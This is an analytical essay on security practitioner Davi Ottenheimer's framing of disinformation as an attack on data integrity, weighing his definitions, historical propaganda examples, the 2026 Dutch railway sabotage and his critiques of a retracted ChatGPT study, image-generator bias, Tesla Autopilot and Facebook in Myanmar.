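# Davi Ottenheimer on AI, Disinformation and Platform Integrity

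## What does Ottenheimer mean by calling disinformation an integrity attack?

Davi Ottenheimer, a computer security practitioner with a history degree, treats disinformation as a security problem. Disinformation is false or misleading information spread with intent to deceive, and public debate mostly leaves it to journalists, teachers and election officials. Ottenheimer calls it an attack on integrity, the part of computer security concerned with whether data is accurate, complete and changed only in authorised ways. On this view, a person who runs a thousand fake accounts resembles an intruder who edits a bank's ledger, because both put false information into something other people rely on. Ottenheimer also holds that artificial intelligence (AI) continues a long history of propaganda.

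Ottenheimer has spent most of his career in companies' security teams. The *About* page of flyingpenguin, his consultancy and blog, lists posts at Yahoo, the storage company EMC and the database company MongoDB. It also lists a master's degree in international history from the London School of Economics, with a thesis on disinformation and asymmetric warfare. In an interview in *CHANGEMAKERS*, he recalls spending 12 hours around 1990 downloading a 30-second video clip to show a politics professor where information warfare was heading. The professor told him to do his homework. Inrupt later hired him as vice president of trust and digital ethics. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, co-founded the company to develop Solid, an open protocol that keeps people's data in stores they control. It is unclear whether Ottenheimer still holds the post. Two versions of his About page, both from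 2024 or later, call him president of flyingpenguin and say that he helps lead security on Solid, but one calls it Inrupt's mission and the other calls it Berners-Lee's. An undated Inrupt leadership page omits him, but none of these pages announces that he has left.

### A leak, an outage and a falsified record

Security courses teach confidentiality, integrity and availability as three classic aims, known as the CIA triad. A University of Illinois lecture slide pairs confidentiality with the threat of leakage, integrity with tampering and availability with vandalism.

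If a thief copies a patient's blood type from a hospital database, a stranger knows something private, but the record is still right and doctors can still use it. If the server goes down, nobody can read the record, but the staff find out within minutes and switch to paper. If someone changes the blood type, the screen loads as usual and the doctor orders the wrong blood. Encryption and backups, the usual remedies for the first two failures, don't help here because they protect and preserve the wrong entry.

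Real attacks can mix these failures. John Pescatore of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, described one in *NewsBites Drilldown for the Week Ending 22 January 2021*. Attackers stole data from the European Medicines Agency, which was a leak, then altered some of it and reposted it so that others could use the bogus version to undermine confidence in COVID-19 vaccines. This could work even if the agency's own files stayed correct, because the public only had to see the altered copies.

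### The 2023 definitions

In *Disinformation History*, a set of 2023 slides mostly about historical cases from American politics and the world wars, Ottenheimer labels disinformation "Integrity Poison". He defines it as generating "uncertainty, or false certainty" by "forcing false information into trusted processes without detection". His one example is an alteration in "representations of public opinion". On the same slide, he also defines disinformation as "Intentional deception to covertly affect decisions" and, in a longer definition, as deliberately obscuring or altering facts to shift power.

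The phrase "trusted processes" is central to this definition. A lie does no harm if the person who hears it ignores it. It does harm when it enters a process that people use to make decisions, such as a vote count, an intelligence report or a list of trending topics, and the process carries on as if its inputs were sound. The changed blood type is an example of this.

In the same slides, Ottenheimer calls information warfare "Directed Disinformation" and defines it as the use and management of communication technology "to force predictable outcomes", such as an advantage over an adversary. He then defines AI with the same sentence, changing only the verb, so that the technology is used "to foresee predictable outcomes". Below this he sums AI up as "Technology meant to predict (control) outcomes" and adds "force?".

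Ottenheimer doesn't spell out the argument, but it is probably that a forecast can change what happens when people act on it. If police send patrols wherever a model predicts crime, they will record more crime there, and the prediction starts to look like control. His definitions are also linked through certainty. He describes intelligence as reaching certainty when surrounded by doubt, and disinformation as producing doubt or false certainty, so disinformation damages the certainty that intelligence is supposed to deliver.

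This is a loose definition of AI. A weather service also uses communication technology to foresee outcomes, but it doesn't force them. The wording works better as a warning about who gains from a prediction than as a way to distinguish AI from other technology.

### The 2017 talk on flawed learning models

Ottenheimer was already using this vocabulary six years earlier. According to his blog post *2017 BSidesLV*, he gave a talk on machine learning at a Las Vegas security conference on 25 July 2017. Learning models get their behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules, so anyone who can corrupt the data can corrupt the behaviour. He wrote in the abstract that all such models have flaws, but that the rising risk of a catastrophic failure was making the robustness of data "a far more immediate concern".

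In the slides for *Hidden Hot Battle Lessons of Cold War*, Ottenheimer renames the triad, changing confidentiality to espionage, availability to sabotage and integrity to subversion. His terms describe things that enemies do, rather than properties of data as the textbook terms do. "Subversion" is also a political word, so he can use it for both a tampered gauge and a rigged public debate.

He then reviews progress on confidentiality, from key-management standards in 2007 to the encryption of single database cells in 2017, and on availability, including a vendor's million-dollar guarantee of zero downtime. He shows the triad again, now with the word "controls" on it twice, and the next slide is about "The Unregulated Data Integrity SNAFU". He appears to mean that the industry had built controls for confidentiality and availability but neglected integrity.

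The slides on manipulated data begin with machinery. A chart shows readings for temperature, pressure, mode and power, with "Real?" written on it twice. The next slide, on subversion, shows the same readings labeled "Distracted" and "Disabled". Ottenheimer then turns to people, under the heading "Manipulating Software Embedded in People", and to a Twitter campaign against the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Citing an investigation by the group Bahrain Watch, he reports that 71% of the campaign's tweets came from bots. Another slide includes the question "Who Controls 'Truth'?", and a closing list of future subversion risks includes education, healthcare policy and election tallies. When he reworked the deck in 2018, he gave the Al Jazeera slide a blunter heading, "We Automate Manipulation".

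Some of Ottenheimer's cases fit the word "attack" badly. Under the heading "Data Integrity Attacks" he includes a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, though nobody had fed the car false data. He concludes from the official investigation that drivers will not give the system the constant attention it requires. The Cold War case in the title fits even less well. By Ottenheimer's account, US Foreign Service experts found in 1975 that there was no real American security interest in Angola, and Henry Kissinger dismissed their analysis. Ottenheimer calls this closing the "learning model", treating the government as a system that learns. The comparison is interesting, but the information was good and Kissinger refused it. Calling that bad judgement an integrity failure stretches the term a long way.

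### An invented example: 300 fake accounts

The Al Jazeera campaign is closest to what Ottenheimer meant in 2023 by altering representations of public opinion. To see how such a campaign can misrepresent opinion, suppose 1,000 real people post on a platform about two proposals, 600 of them for A and 400 for B. Someone then opens 300 fake accounts, and each one posts for B. The platform now shows B ahead by 700 to 600, or about 54% support, when its real support is 40%. Even 201 fake accounts would have put B ahead.

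Anyone who uses the platform to gauge opinion, such as a journalist or a minister, gets a false picture, and so does the platform's own ranking software. This happens even though every post is stored exactly as its sender wrote it, no one broke into an account, nothing private leaked and the site never went down.

Whether this is an integrity failure depends on what "integrity" covers, and people use the word for at least three properties. One is that data is unaltered, which security tools check very well. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, and stores it. If anyone changes a character, the fingerprint no longer matches. If an intruder had rewritten 101 of the posts for A as posts for B, B would have led by 501 to 499, and a comparison with stored hashes would have exposed every edit. The same comparison would not detect the 300 fake accounts, because they didn't alter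 any existing posts.

Authenticity, meaning that data comes from whom it appears to come from, is a separate property. Rolling Thunder Security's *The Question Behind the Model* describes a message that arrives unchanged from a forged sender. It has integrity in the strict sense, "but its provenance is a lie". Donn Parker proposed a six-part extension of the triad in 1998 to address gaps like this one. Tools can check authenticity in part. A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key sent a message, and a login proves that someone had the password, but neither proves that 300 accounts belong to 300 people. To establish that, a platform needs identity checks or has to infer the answer from behaviour. The Al Jazeera slide, for example, shows that 1,428 of the 2,338 bot accounts created in 2016 dated from April and May. A cluster like that is good evidence of coordination,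 but it is probabilistic, unlike a failed hash check.

The remaining property is truth. If one of the 600 real supporters of A posts under her own name that proposal B would close the local hospital, and it wouldn't, her post is authentic and unaltered but false. No standard security tool can detect that, so someone has to check whether the proposal would close the hospital.

Strictly, then, the 300 accounts are a failure of authenticity. Ottenheimer's label can still be defended if the record in question is the tally rather than the single post. A tally meant to count people is inaccurate if 300 of its entries have no people behind them, and it has been changed without authorisation, much like a stuffed ballot box. But this defence depends on a rule about what the tally is for. If a platform allows one person to run many accounts, the extra posts break no rule, and the error lies with whoever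 mistook a count of posts for a count of citizens. Anyone who calls something an integrity attack therefore needs to say which process people trusted and what they trusted it to do, which Ottenheimer often doesn't.

### Does it need intent?

His 2023 wordings differ on whether an integrity attack must be intentional. The one about forcing false information into trusted processes includes no motive, although "forcing" suggests that somebody is pushing. The next one requires "Intentional deception". A man might forward a false cancer cure to his family because he believes in it. False information has then entered a trusted process unnoticed, so the first wording arguably covers him. The second excludes him, and researchers would usually call his message misinformation.

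General security usage does not settle the matter, because a loss of integrity doesn't need a culprit. A failing disk can corrupt a record as thoroughly as a thief can. TaoSecurity's *Attacks Upon Integrity* (2008), an early attempt to include false news under the heading, refers to "outright falsehoods, either by mistake, mischief, or malice". An attack, however, needs an attacker. The tidy solution is to use "integrity failure" for everything, including accidents, and to keep "integrity attack" and "disinformation" for deliberate acts.

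Ottenheimer doesn't keep to that distinction. In the 2023 slides on disinformation, he also compares the Titanic with Tesla's cars under the heading "Design Integrity Failures", and in blog posts from 2026 he uses "integrity breach" for errors and bias as well as for deception. This broad usage obscures a practical difference. A company's careless product and a state's covert campaign both leave people with false beliefs, but the product needs better testing, while countering the campaign means finding and stopping an opponent.

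### Others who made the same move, and Rogers's doubts

Ottenheimer was neither the first nor the only person to class false news as an integrity problem. The 2008 TaoSecurity post said attackers had targeted availability in the mid-1990s, confidentiality in the late 1990s and integrity from the start of the 2000s. Its author had expected them to tamper with genuine data, but they produced complete fabrications instead, such as a fake press release and fake posts about Steve Jobs having a heart attack. He thought digital signatures would help for a while, until attackers found ways round them. The abstract of a 2018 RSA Conference session, *#FakeNews as an Information Security Problem*, criticised the field for mostly taking integrity for granted. A later primer, Hacking But Legal's *Disinformation for Infosec Wonks*, considered confidentiality, integrity and availability in turn and also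 chose integrity, on the grounds that disinformation mostly concerns public material and often thrives on being too available.

The most useful version comes from Danny Rogers, a physicist who co-founded the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that rates websites for their risk of carrying disinformation. In *Disinformation and Its Threat to Democracy*, a talk to a security audience, Rogers (2022) agreed that disinformation is "in a way" an integrity attack, but he was uneasy with the label. He pointed out that security people are used to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a server is up or a hash checks out, while disinformation is "not a binary thing".

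Rogers gave the example of the North American air defence command, which pretends to track Santa Claus every Christmas Eve. The claim is false, but nobody wants to suppress it. He also cited a Breitbart News page that collected crimes by undocumented immigrants. He granted that each story was accurate, but argued that together they gave the impression that such immigrants commit more than their share of crime, which he said the statistics contradict. Such a page would pass all the tests in the previous example, since its stories are unaltered, come from where they appear to come from and are true. Ottenheimer's phrase "false information" doesn't cover it either, though his longer wording about deliberate obfuscation might.

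Another of Rogers's remarks fits poorly with the words "without detection". He described the Russian government filling Facebook with garbage so that nobody would trust it enough to organise protests there. This is a clear case of what Ottenheimer calls generating uncertainty, but it can work on people who know they are looking at garbage, partly because they notice it.

Rogers doubted that fact-checking could supply the missing test for truth. He said it is slow manual work, and that calling out a lie can entrench believers or send traffic to the source. His organisation asks instead whether a narrative is intentionally misleading, whether it is adversarial and whether it creates a risk of harm. These questions handle Santa Claus and the crime page better than a true-or-false test does. But they give up most of what made the security framing attractive, because engineers who compare hashes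 will get the same answer, while honest people may well disagree about whether a page of accurate stories is adversarial and harmful. Breitbart, for example, told Rogers that its stories were true.

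## What do his historical propaganda comparisons show?

Most of the 2023 slides are about history, because Ottenheimer wants to show that people corrupted trusted processes long before computers. The cases range from the American Revolution to a Soviet rumour about AIDS in the 1980s, and he usually gives each one a few lines and a link. Several are sound, but a few contain errors that change their meaning.

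### Kansas, 1855

In 1854 Congress passed Senator Stephen Douglas's Kansas-Nebraska Act, which lifted a ban on slavery in the region and let settlers decide through elections whether to allow it. Kansas bordered Missouri, a slave state. Tony O'Bryan of the University of Missouri-Kansas City writes that a census in early March 1855 counted 2,905 voters in Kansas, yet an election 30 days later produced over 6,000 votes. A history in the online Kansas Collection puts the legal votes at 1,410, which would make more than three-quarters of the total illegal. According to Jefferson Jayhawkers' *Kansas Territory Elections 1855* (2016), one district had 96 qualified voters, 12 of whom voted, but the count came to 239.

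The extra voters were Missourians, led by their senator, David Atchison, and others. They threatened election judges with injury or death and stuffed ballot boxes, according to Civil War on the Western Border's *The Contested Election of 1855*. Historians don't dispute the fraud, and Civil War on the Western Border's *Bogus Legislature* ranks it among the most notorious in nineteenth-century America.

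Of Ottenheimer's cases, this one comes closest to the example in his own definition, an altered representation of public opinion. But it fits badly with his words "without detection". The Missourians came armed, brought tents and said openly that they had come to vote. They didn't need to fool anyone, because they had enough men to take over the polls. They also had a legal argument, printed in a broadside, that the law set no minimum period of residence, so anyone in Kansas on election day counted as a voter. If that was right, the tally was accurate. The Missourians also accused the Emigrant Aid Company, which helped antislavery settlers move from New England, of importing voters of its own, and an older state history on KSGenWeb accepts the charge. But a settler who stayed had a much better claim to vote than a man who went home to Missouri afterwards.

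Ottenheimer thinks the pro-slavery side won the count but then lost the information war. In his account, lifting the ban on slavery roused opponents such as Abraham Lincoln and the militant abolitionist John Brown. Missouri's violence and propaganda were meant to force Kansas to side with slavery, but abolitionists won the public argument by 1857, and Kansas became a free state in 1861. He quotes Lincoln's attack on the idea that enslaving other people could be a right of self-government. He also acknowledges that both sides used propaganda, citing Erik Schmeller's article on *New York Times* correspondents as propagandists for a free Kansas.

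Much of this is plausible. Murrin (1999), in *Liberty Equality Power*, notes that the Republican press labeled the Missourians "border ruffians", a term historians still use. But Ottenheimer's example of the 1857 victory is the Lincoln-Douglas debates, which took place in 1858. He also leaves out causes other than publicity. Northern settlers kept arriving, and in October 1857 the territory's governor, Robert Walker, threw out fraudulent returns, which gave the free-state party control of the legislature. A writer concerned with integrity could have made more of that correction.

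### Lincoln's head on Calhoun's body

The picture of Lincoln that Ottenheimer uses shows Lincoln's head on the body of John C. Calhoun, the senator from South Carolina who called slavery a positive good. Ottenheimer dates the picture to 1860 and says the head came from a photograph for that year's presidential campaign.

The date is wrong. The Mississippi State University Libraries catalogue traces the print to an 1852 engraving of Calhoun and an 1864 photograph of Lincoln, and Lincoln Memorial Shrine's *19th Century Photoshop* dates it to about 1865. The wording in the print also helps date it. The papers on Calhoun's table read "strict constitution", "free trade" and "the sovereignty of the states". Freethought Blogs' *Lincoln's Body Double* (2017) reports that the altered version has "constitution", "union" and "proclamation of freedom" instead. Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation took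 effect in 1863.

Those five years matter because a doctored picture might have influenced the election if it had appeared during the campaign, but not in 1865. Another member's reply in ELCore's (2017) forum thread, *Image of Lincoln's Head on Calhoun's Body*, summarises the explanation of Stefan Lorant, who compiled a picture biography of Lincoln. He said demand for portraits after the assassination was so great that publishers put Lincoln's head on whatever engravings they had. They also used the bodies from engravings of Martin Van Buren, Andrew Jackson and John C. Frémont. The Lincoln Memorial Shrine adds that engravers used such composites to make Lincoln look like a great statesman.

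The print may well have fooled its buyers, but the publishers wanted sales, and there is no sign they were trying to influence a decision. It is therefore a poor example of disinformation as Ottenheimer defines it, though it is good evidence that people faked pictures long before Photoshop.

### Woodrow Wilson and the claim that America came first

When he posted the slides, Ottenheimer summed up the talk by saying that America before the First World War "pioneered centralized government disinformation tactics", and that Germany and Russia learned from them. His main example is the Committee on Public Information, which President Woodrow Wilson created in April 1917. Ottenheimer calls it a "Ministry of Disinformation" and lists its divisions for speakers, films, foreign-language newspapers and free advertising.

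The committee was a large, centralised propaganda agency, but it isn't evidence that America came first. Wilson set it up a week after the United States entered the war, well into the third year of fighting in Europe. Britain had opened its War Propaganda Bureau at Wellington House in London in September 1914. The British bureau also fits the word "disinformation" better in one respect, because it worked in secret and hid the government's part in the books and pamphlets it commissioned, many of them for American readers. Wilson's committee mostly worked under its own name.

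Ottenheimer's narrower claim in the slides, that Wilson's agency came before those of Stalin and Hitler, is true. His point about learning also has some merit. In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler praised British and American war propaganda and called Germany's inept. This is evidence of American influence, but Hitler admired British propaganda at least as much.

Two other claims about Wilson are wrong or unproven. Ottenheimer calls him "KKK President" and says that he restarted the Ku Klux Klan in 1916. William J. Simmons, a former preacher, restarted it near Atlanta in November 1915, and Wilson didn't lead it. Wilson does bear some blame for the climate in which the Klan grew, because he helped to make its ideas respectable. His administration segregated federal offices, and he held a White House screening of *The Birth of a Nation*, a film that glorifies the original Klan. Simmons used the film's popularity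 to recruit members.

Ottenheimer's other claim is that a bomb that killed ten people at a San Francisco parade in July 1916 was a German attack, and that Wilson falsely blamed labour leaders for it. Nobody has established who planted the bomb. German agents were plotting sabotage on the West Coast at the time, so the theory isn't absurd, but historians have also suspected anarchists. The false accusation came from the city's district attorney, who used perjured testimony to convict two labour activists, Thomas Mooney and Warren Billings. Wilson did nearly the opposite of what Ottenheimer alleges. He had a commission examine the case and then asked California's governor to spare Mooney's life.

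### Wartime tricks, a Soviet rumour and a Kansas newspaper

Operation Mincemeat fits Ottenheimer's definition better than Kansas does. In 1943 British intelligence dressed a corpse as an officer, "Major Martin", attached a case of false papers and left the body where Spanish fishermen would find it. German agents copied the papers and forwarded them to headquarters. The papers indicated that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia, so Germany reinforced Greece, but the Allies landed in Sicily. The forgery reached German decision-makers undetected through a trusted process, their own reporting chain. Ottenheimer also lists a similar British operation near Beersheba in Palestine in October 1917, when an officer dropped a haversack of false papers for Ottoman troops to find.

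The carrot story is less clear. As Ottenheimer tells it, Britain's Air Ministry credited carrots for the eyesight of John "Cat's Eyes" Cunningham, a pilot with 20 kills, 19 of them at night. Cunningham was actually using airborne radar, which the ministry wanted to hide. Many people in Britain believed the story, and some still do. There is little evidence that it fooled the Luftwaffe, which knew about radar because Germany had its own, so the ministry may have mostly misled its own public.

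Ottenheimer's next example is the Soviet propaganda of the 1980s that blamed AIDS on the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He says that the Soviets planted the story in 1983 through an Indian outlet set up to spread propaganda, and that Soviet media repeated it 32 times between January and June 1987. Planting it abroad hid its origin, because Soviet journalists could then cite what looked like an independent foreign report. Historians accept the outline, and in 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russian foreign intelligence, acknowledged the Soviet role. The 32 mentions show how often Soviet media ran the story, but not how many people believed it. Ottenheimer adds that Soviet health officials were giving their own public accurate information at the same time.

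Ottenheimer also cites a clipping from a Kansas newspaper, the *Medicine Lodge Cresset* of 17 February 1887, that contains the word "disinformation". He uses it against Americans who accused the Soviets of inventing *dezinformatsiya*. The clipping proves that the English word is older than the Soviet Union, but not that Russians took the practice from America, or even that the Kansas editor meant what people mean by the word now. Anyone could have formed the word by adding "dis" to "information", so one appearance in a small-town paper is weak evidence of common usage.

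### The Dutch railways and a German front organisation

In September 2026 Ottenheimer compared railway sabotage in the Netherlands with a German operation from the First World War. On 15 September saboteurs had fastened metal pipes to the tracks and stopped trains across much of the country. Early reports blamed farmers angry about government plans to cut nitrogen pollution. In *Russian “Simpler Job”* and another post that month, Ottenheimer argued that the farmers might be cover for Russia.

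The method is a good example of an integrity attack, although it has nothing to do with propaganda. A signalling system sends a current through the rails, and a train's wheels connect the two rails and divert it, so the system treats a loss of current as a train. A pipe across the rails also diverts the current, which turns the signals red when no train is there, and staff have to walk the line to find the pipe. Ottenheimer says the failure of input integrity also makes the line unavailable.

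His historical comparison is with Franz von Rintelen, a German officer who tried to stop American munitions from reaching Germany's enemies in 1915, when the United States was still neutral. By Ottenheimer's account, Rintelen spent half a million dollars on Labor's National Peace Council, a front organisation that promoted strikes at munitions plants. The workers' grievances were real, so the German operation looked like an American labour dispute. Rintelen did fund the council, and a New York jury convicted him in 1917 of conspiring to restrain trade. It is much harder to say how many strikes the money caused, since munitions workers had their own reasons to walk out. Ottenheimer also cites a count of 43 American factories that had unexplained fires or explosions between 1915 and 1917. German agents may have caused some of these, but munitions plants also have accidental fires and explosions.

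His case for Russian involvement in the Dutch sabotage is circumstantial. Four days before the sabotage, the Dutch military had moved 16 railway carriages, intended for evacuating casualties, to a depot at Amersfoort. Three of the nine sabotaged places that Ottenheimer names lie along the carriages' route. Nobody claimed responsibility, although activists usually want the credit, and he thinks farmers had little to gain from stopping trains. He also points to American charges, made public on the day of the sabotage, against five members of a network working for Russian intelligence. Its officers paid one recruit $200 to photograph an address and, when he refused to commit murder, suggested arson.

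The charges are good evidence of how Russia recruits saboteurs, but they don't connect Russia to the Dutch pipes. The route is weak evidence too. *Farmers used WhatsApp to promote railway sabotage* (Pascoe, 2026) reports pipes and burning hay bales at 35 locations, so widely scattered that a few would probably lie along any major route. The date also has a possible domestic explanation. *Third suspect arrested over nationwide railway sabotage campaign* (Darroch, 2026) notes that it was the day of the state opening of parliament and the annual budget. The lack of a claim of responsibility proves little either, because Ottenheimer attributes two Berlin power cuts to a front even though somebody did claim them. Whether anyone claims an attack is not much use for identifying who did it if a claim can indicate a front and silence a foreign service.

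Ottenheimer also worries that investigators will treat such cases as local politics and neglect counterintelligence. In this case, the Dutch intelligence service AIVD said on the first day that it was investigating where the sabotage came from (Transport Online, *AIVD doet onderzoek naar spoorsabotage*, 2026).

By early December the public evidence pointed more towards the farmers, but it hadn't settled the question. The Dutch prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie) gave an update on 2 December in *Opnieuw verdachte aangehouden in onderzoek naar spoorincidenten Prinsjesdag* (2026). Police had arrested a man and a woman in November on suspicion of explaining at a meeting how to disrupt the tracks. On 1 December they arrested a 56-year-old man from Deurne on suspicion of direct involvement. The authorities released all three on the day of their arrest, but they remain suspects. The prosecutors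 said the investigation was still very active and didn't mention a foreign state.

Hart van Nederland reports in *Verdachten spoorsabotage Prinsjesdag eerder opgepakt in soevereinenzaak* (2026) that the couple arrested in November had been suspects in an earlier inquiry into "sovereign citizens" (people who reject the state's authority) and an alleged plan to attack the 2025 NATO summit in The Hague. Prosecutors dropped that case for lack of evidence.

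Then the television programme Nieuwsuur revealed messages from a WhatsApp group in which farmers called the sabotage "the morning ritual". According to Pascoe, a member using the name "Vladimir Putin" shared instructions for placing the pipes. The member's phone number belonged to a veal farmer, who denied involvement and later said he often forwarded messages without reading them properly.

Ottenheimer ended *Simpler Job* with three questions for investigators, which are better than his circumstantial case. He asked whether the technique came from someone outside farming, whether the pipes were uniform, which would suggest a supplier, and whether anyone received money. The first question is still open, since a man who forwards instructions may not know who wrote them. Joop's *Saboteurs spoor gebruikten precies op maat gemaakte buizen* quotes an official at the track manager ProRail as saying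 that the saboteurs looked up the exact measurements and made the pipes to fit. This shows careful preparation, but a farmer with a workshop could do it as easily as a foreign agent. Investigators have announced nothing about money.

### What a resemblance can prove

The Dutch questions show that Ottenheimer's history is useful for suggesting what to investigate. Methods recur, as they did at Beersheba and in Mincemeat, and someone who knows how Rintelen worked will think to ask who paid for a protest. But nobody can identify the culprit from a resemblance alone. Americans learned about the German network in 1915 partly because a US agent took a briefcase from a German official, Heinrich Albert, and a newspaper printed the papers in it. In July 1916 an explosion destroyed the munitions depot at Black Tom in New York harbour, and an international commission did not hold Germany responsible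 until 1939.

The comparisons also don't show scale or effect. Ottenheimer does address scale near the start of the slides, where he considers the story that British pilots tipped over German V-1 flying bombs in 1944. He gives figures of about 12 tipped and 1,942 destroyed, so the story is true, but such feats were very rare. He gives no such figures when he later writes "1860 Doctored Pictures = 2015 Doctored Pictures", so readers can't tell whether doctored pictures were about as numerous in 2015 as in 1860 or far more so.

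## How does he apply the idea to AI output and social media?

Near the end of the 2023 slides, Ottenheimer turns from history to AI. He writes that people can use new technology to "control and curate" beliefs, "just like it always has". This could mean only that propagandists have the same goals as before and use similar methods, which few historians would dispute. It could also mean that AI hasn't changed the size of the problem much, which is much more doubtful.

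On the next slide he adds that disruptive technology will disrupt people "unskilled to handle truth", because most of them live by routine and seldom have to use their judgement. He illustrates this with a wartime press photograph of Indian soldiers in the Egyptian desert, laughing at leaflets that Erwin Rommel's forces had dropped behind British lines. According to the caption, the leaflets were in Hindustani but too crude to work. The caption came from an Allied press agency, which had its own reasons to report that enemy propaganda was failing. If it is right, the photograph fits his claim poorly, because the soldiers saw through the leaflets and the Germans lacked someone who could write good Hindustani, which a language model can now produce in seconds.

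### Old pictures and synthetic films

Ottenheimer pairs the Lincoln print with the doctored pictures of 2015, and a 1915 "disinformation movie" with a 2015 "synthetic" movie. The 1915 film is presumably *The Birth of a Nation*, which he attacks earlier in the slides. The 2015 date for the synthetic movie is puzzling because the paper he links to is from October 2022. It describes Phenaki, a Google system that generates video from written descriptions, which nobody could have used to make a film in 2015.

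*The Birth of a Nation* and AI-generated video can both show events that never happened. But audiences in 1915 knew they were watching actors. The film misled them about what Reconstruction had been like, whereas a synthetic clip can mislead people about whether a camera recorded anything at all. The film also needed a large cast, months of work and cinemas willing to show it, and its opponents asked cities to ban it. Someone with a video generator can make and share a clip without a cast, months of work or a cinema.

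### The retracted study of ChatGPT

His most developed AI case concerns a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies, on whether ChatGPT helps students learn. A Springer Nature journal published it on 6 May 2025. The paper reported that ChatGPT improved students' performance and, as quoted by TechSpot, had a "moderately positive impact" on how they perceived their learning. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) links the study's popularity to technology companies' efforts to get more AI into education. The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, citing "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis", as quoted in the Centre for Research in Digital Education's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026).

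By then the study had about half a million readers and 504 citations, 262 of them in Springer Nature's own journals. In flyingpenguin's *Integrity Breach: Who’s Revoking the Retracted ChatGPT in Education Study?* (2026), Ottenheimer complains that the publisher logged the breach without clearing it. He compares the study to a cryptographic key. A browser trusts a website's certificate because a higher authority signed it, and if that authority loses its standing, so does everything it signed. He thinks citing papers should work similarly, and asks whether the "graph" shouldn't "re-run" after a node fails. He had found no sign of anyone flagging the citing papers for review, while Springer Nature kept hosting and earning money from them. He adds that privacy breaches have had first-class treatment since 2003.

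The complaint about the missing follow-up is fair, but the comparison with keys goes too far. A certificate is worthless without the authority above it, but a paper can cite a study without relying on its results. An author may mention the ChatGPT study in an introduction to show that the subject is popular, or cite it to criticise it. Neither use requires more than a correcting footnote. But suppose a later review averages four estimates of ChatGPT's effect, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and the last comes from the retracted study. Removing that estimate lowers the average from 0.45 to 0.3, which cuts the review's main finding by a third. Ottenheimer doesn't sort the 262 citations into these kinds, so his figure is an upper limit on the damage inside the publisher's journals, and the real damage could be far smaller.

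He also says the claim that ChatGPT helps learning is now "disinformation", which the 262 papers can keep alive "without any root". Both descriptions are doubtful. Discrepancies in a meta-analysis can come from carelessness, and the authors' failure to answer correspondence doesn't prove that they meant to deceive anyone. A retraction removes a reason to believe a claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. This claim also has other support. The National Education Policy Center says that researchers on AI in education turn out meta-analyses "at an industrial rate and scale", and reports that Alyssa Lawson and colleagues examined the retracted study alongside a second one that also found benefits. Correcting every paper that cited the retracted study would not affect the second one.

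Ottenheimer's point about the speed of correction is better supported. He says the retraction got little attention until Ben Williamson, an Edinburgh lecturer, posted about it on Bluesky. American media then approached Williamson, so the news did spread, but it started almost a year after the original and depended on someone outside the publisher.

### An image generator and a car

In another 2026 post on flyingpenguin, *AI Racist Slop*, Ottenheimer invites readers to test an image generator. He first asks for a white man in a T-shirt, then for the word "ebola" on the shirt, and then repeats the request, insisting more and more strongly that the man be white and not black. This implies that the generator kept drawing a Black man once the prompt mentioned the disease. He calls this the kind of integrity breach that is "still trivial to find after a decade of reporting them".

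Such an association is quite plausible, since news photographs of Ebola outbreaks mostly show Africans and a model trained on them could learn it. But his test is weak evidence, because Ottenheimer doesn't name the generator or say how many images he made for each prompt. His last prompt also makes several possible faults hard to tell apart. Image generators often handle negation badly, so the words "not a black man" may make a Black man more likely. The generator could also apply "white" to the shirt, which may be why he ends by specifying a blue one. A better test would produce a few hundred images per prompt and replace "ebola" with "flu" or the name of a university.

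His prompts contain a useful distinction. When a user asks for a white man and gets a Black one, the output is wrong because it doesn't match the request, and anyone can check that. Another prompt asks only for "a man", so no single picture is wrong. Bias would appear only in the proportions across many pictures, and someone would have to decide what the right proportions are.

In the 2023 slides, Ottenheimer accuses Tesla of using disinformation to hide safety risks. He counts 41 deaths from workplace robots in the United States over 25 years, or 1.6 a year, and over 35 deaths involving Tesla's Autopilot in about seven years, or 5 a year. The robot figure comes from Larry Layne's study of deaths between 1992 and 2017, though Ottenheimer describes the period as the 25 years since 1997. His arithmetic is correct, but deaths per year don't measure danger unless we know how much people used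 each machine.

Ottenheimer gives no mileage for Autopilot, so his figures don't show whether it is more or less deadly than average driving. Across all driving in America, there are roughly 13 deaths per billion miles. If drivers covered a billion miles a year on Autopilot, five deaths would be well under that average, but if they covered only 100 million, five deaths would amount to 50 per billion, nearly four times the average. Factory robot deaths can't be compared per mile, because the risk depends on the hours people spend near the robots. The robot count also includes only people killed at work, while a road crash can kill passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars. His figure of 736 Autopilot crashes since 2019 also lacks mileage, and Autopilot doesn't always cause the crashes that happen while it is on.

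None of these numbers helps establish whether Tesla hid anything. Tesla's own safety reports would have been better evidence. For years they compared crashes per mile on Autopilot, used mostly on motorways, with crashes per mile on all American roads. Motorways are safer per mile, so the comparison made Autopilot look safer than it was. Even these reports would show only that Tesla used a misleading statistic, not that managers knew of a danger and concealed it.

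One label can cover the study, the generator and the car if it means only that people relied on something faulty, but it gives little help with what to do next. Someone has to recheck the study's calculations, count the generator's pictures and find out what Tesla's managers knew. Intent matters only to the Tesla inquiry, yet Ottenheimer also calls the study "disinformation", which assumes an intent to deceive that he hasn't investigated.

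### Facebook and Myanmar

Ottenheimer's criticism of platforms is older and angrier. *Can Facebook's CSO be Held Liable for Atrocity Crimes?* (flyingpenguin, 2019) is about Alex Stamos, who became Facebook's chief security officer (CSO) in 2015, and the persecution of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. Ottenheimer cites Raymond Serrato's analysis of about 15,000 Facebook posts from supporters of a hardline nationalist group. The posts spiked on 24 and 25 August 2017, when Rohingya militants attacked government forces and the army began the operation that drove hundreds of thousands of people out of the country. People had warned Facebook of the danger as early as 2015, but in October 2017 Stamos told journalists to talk to people who "had to solve these problems" and warned that Facebook shouldn't become a "Ministry of Truth". Ottenheimer compares him to a security chief who won't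 run a firewall because it might hurt the business, and concludes that holding a CSO accountable for atrocity crimes is the logical next step.

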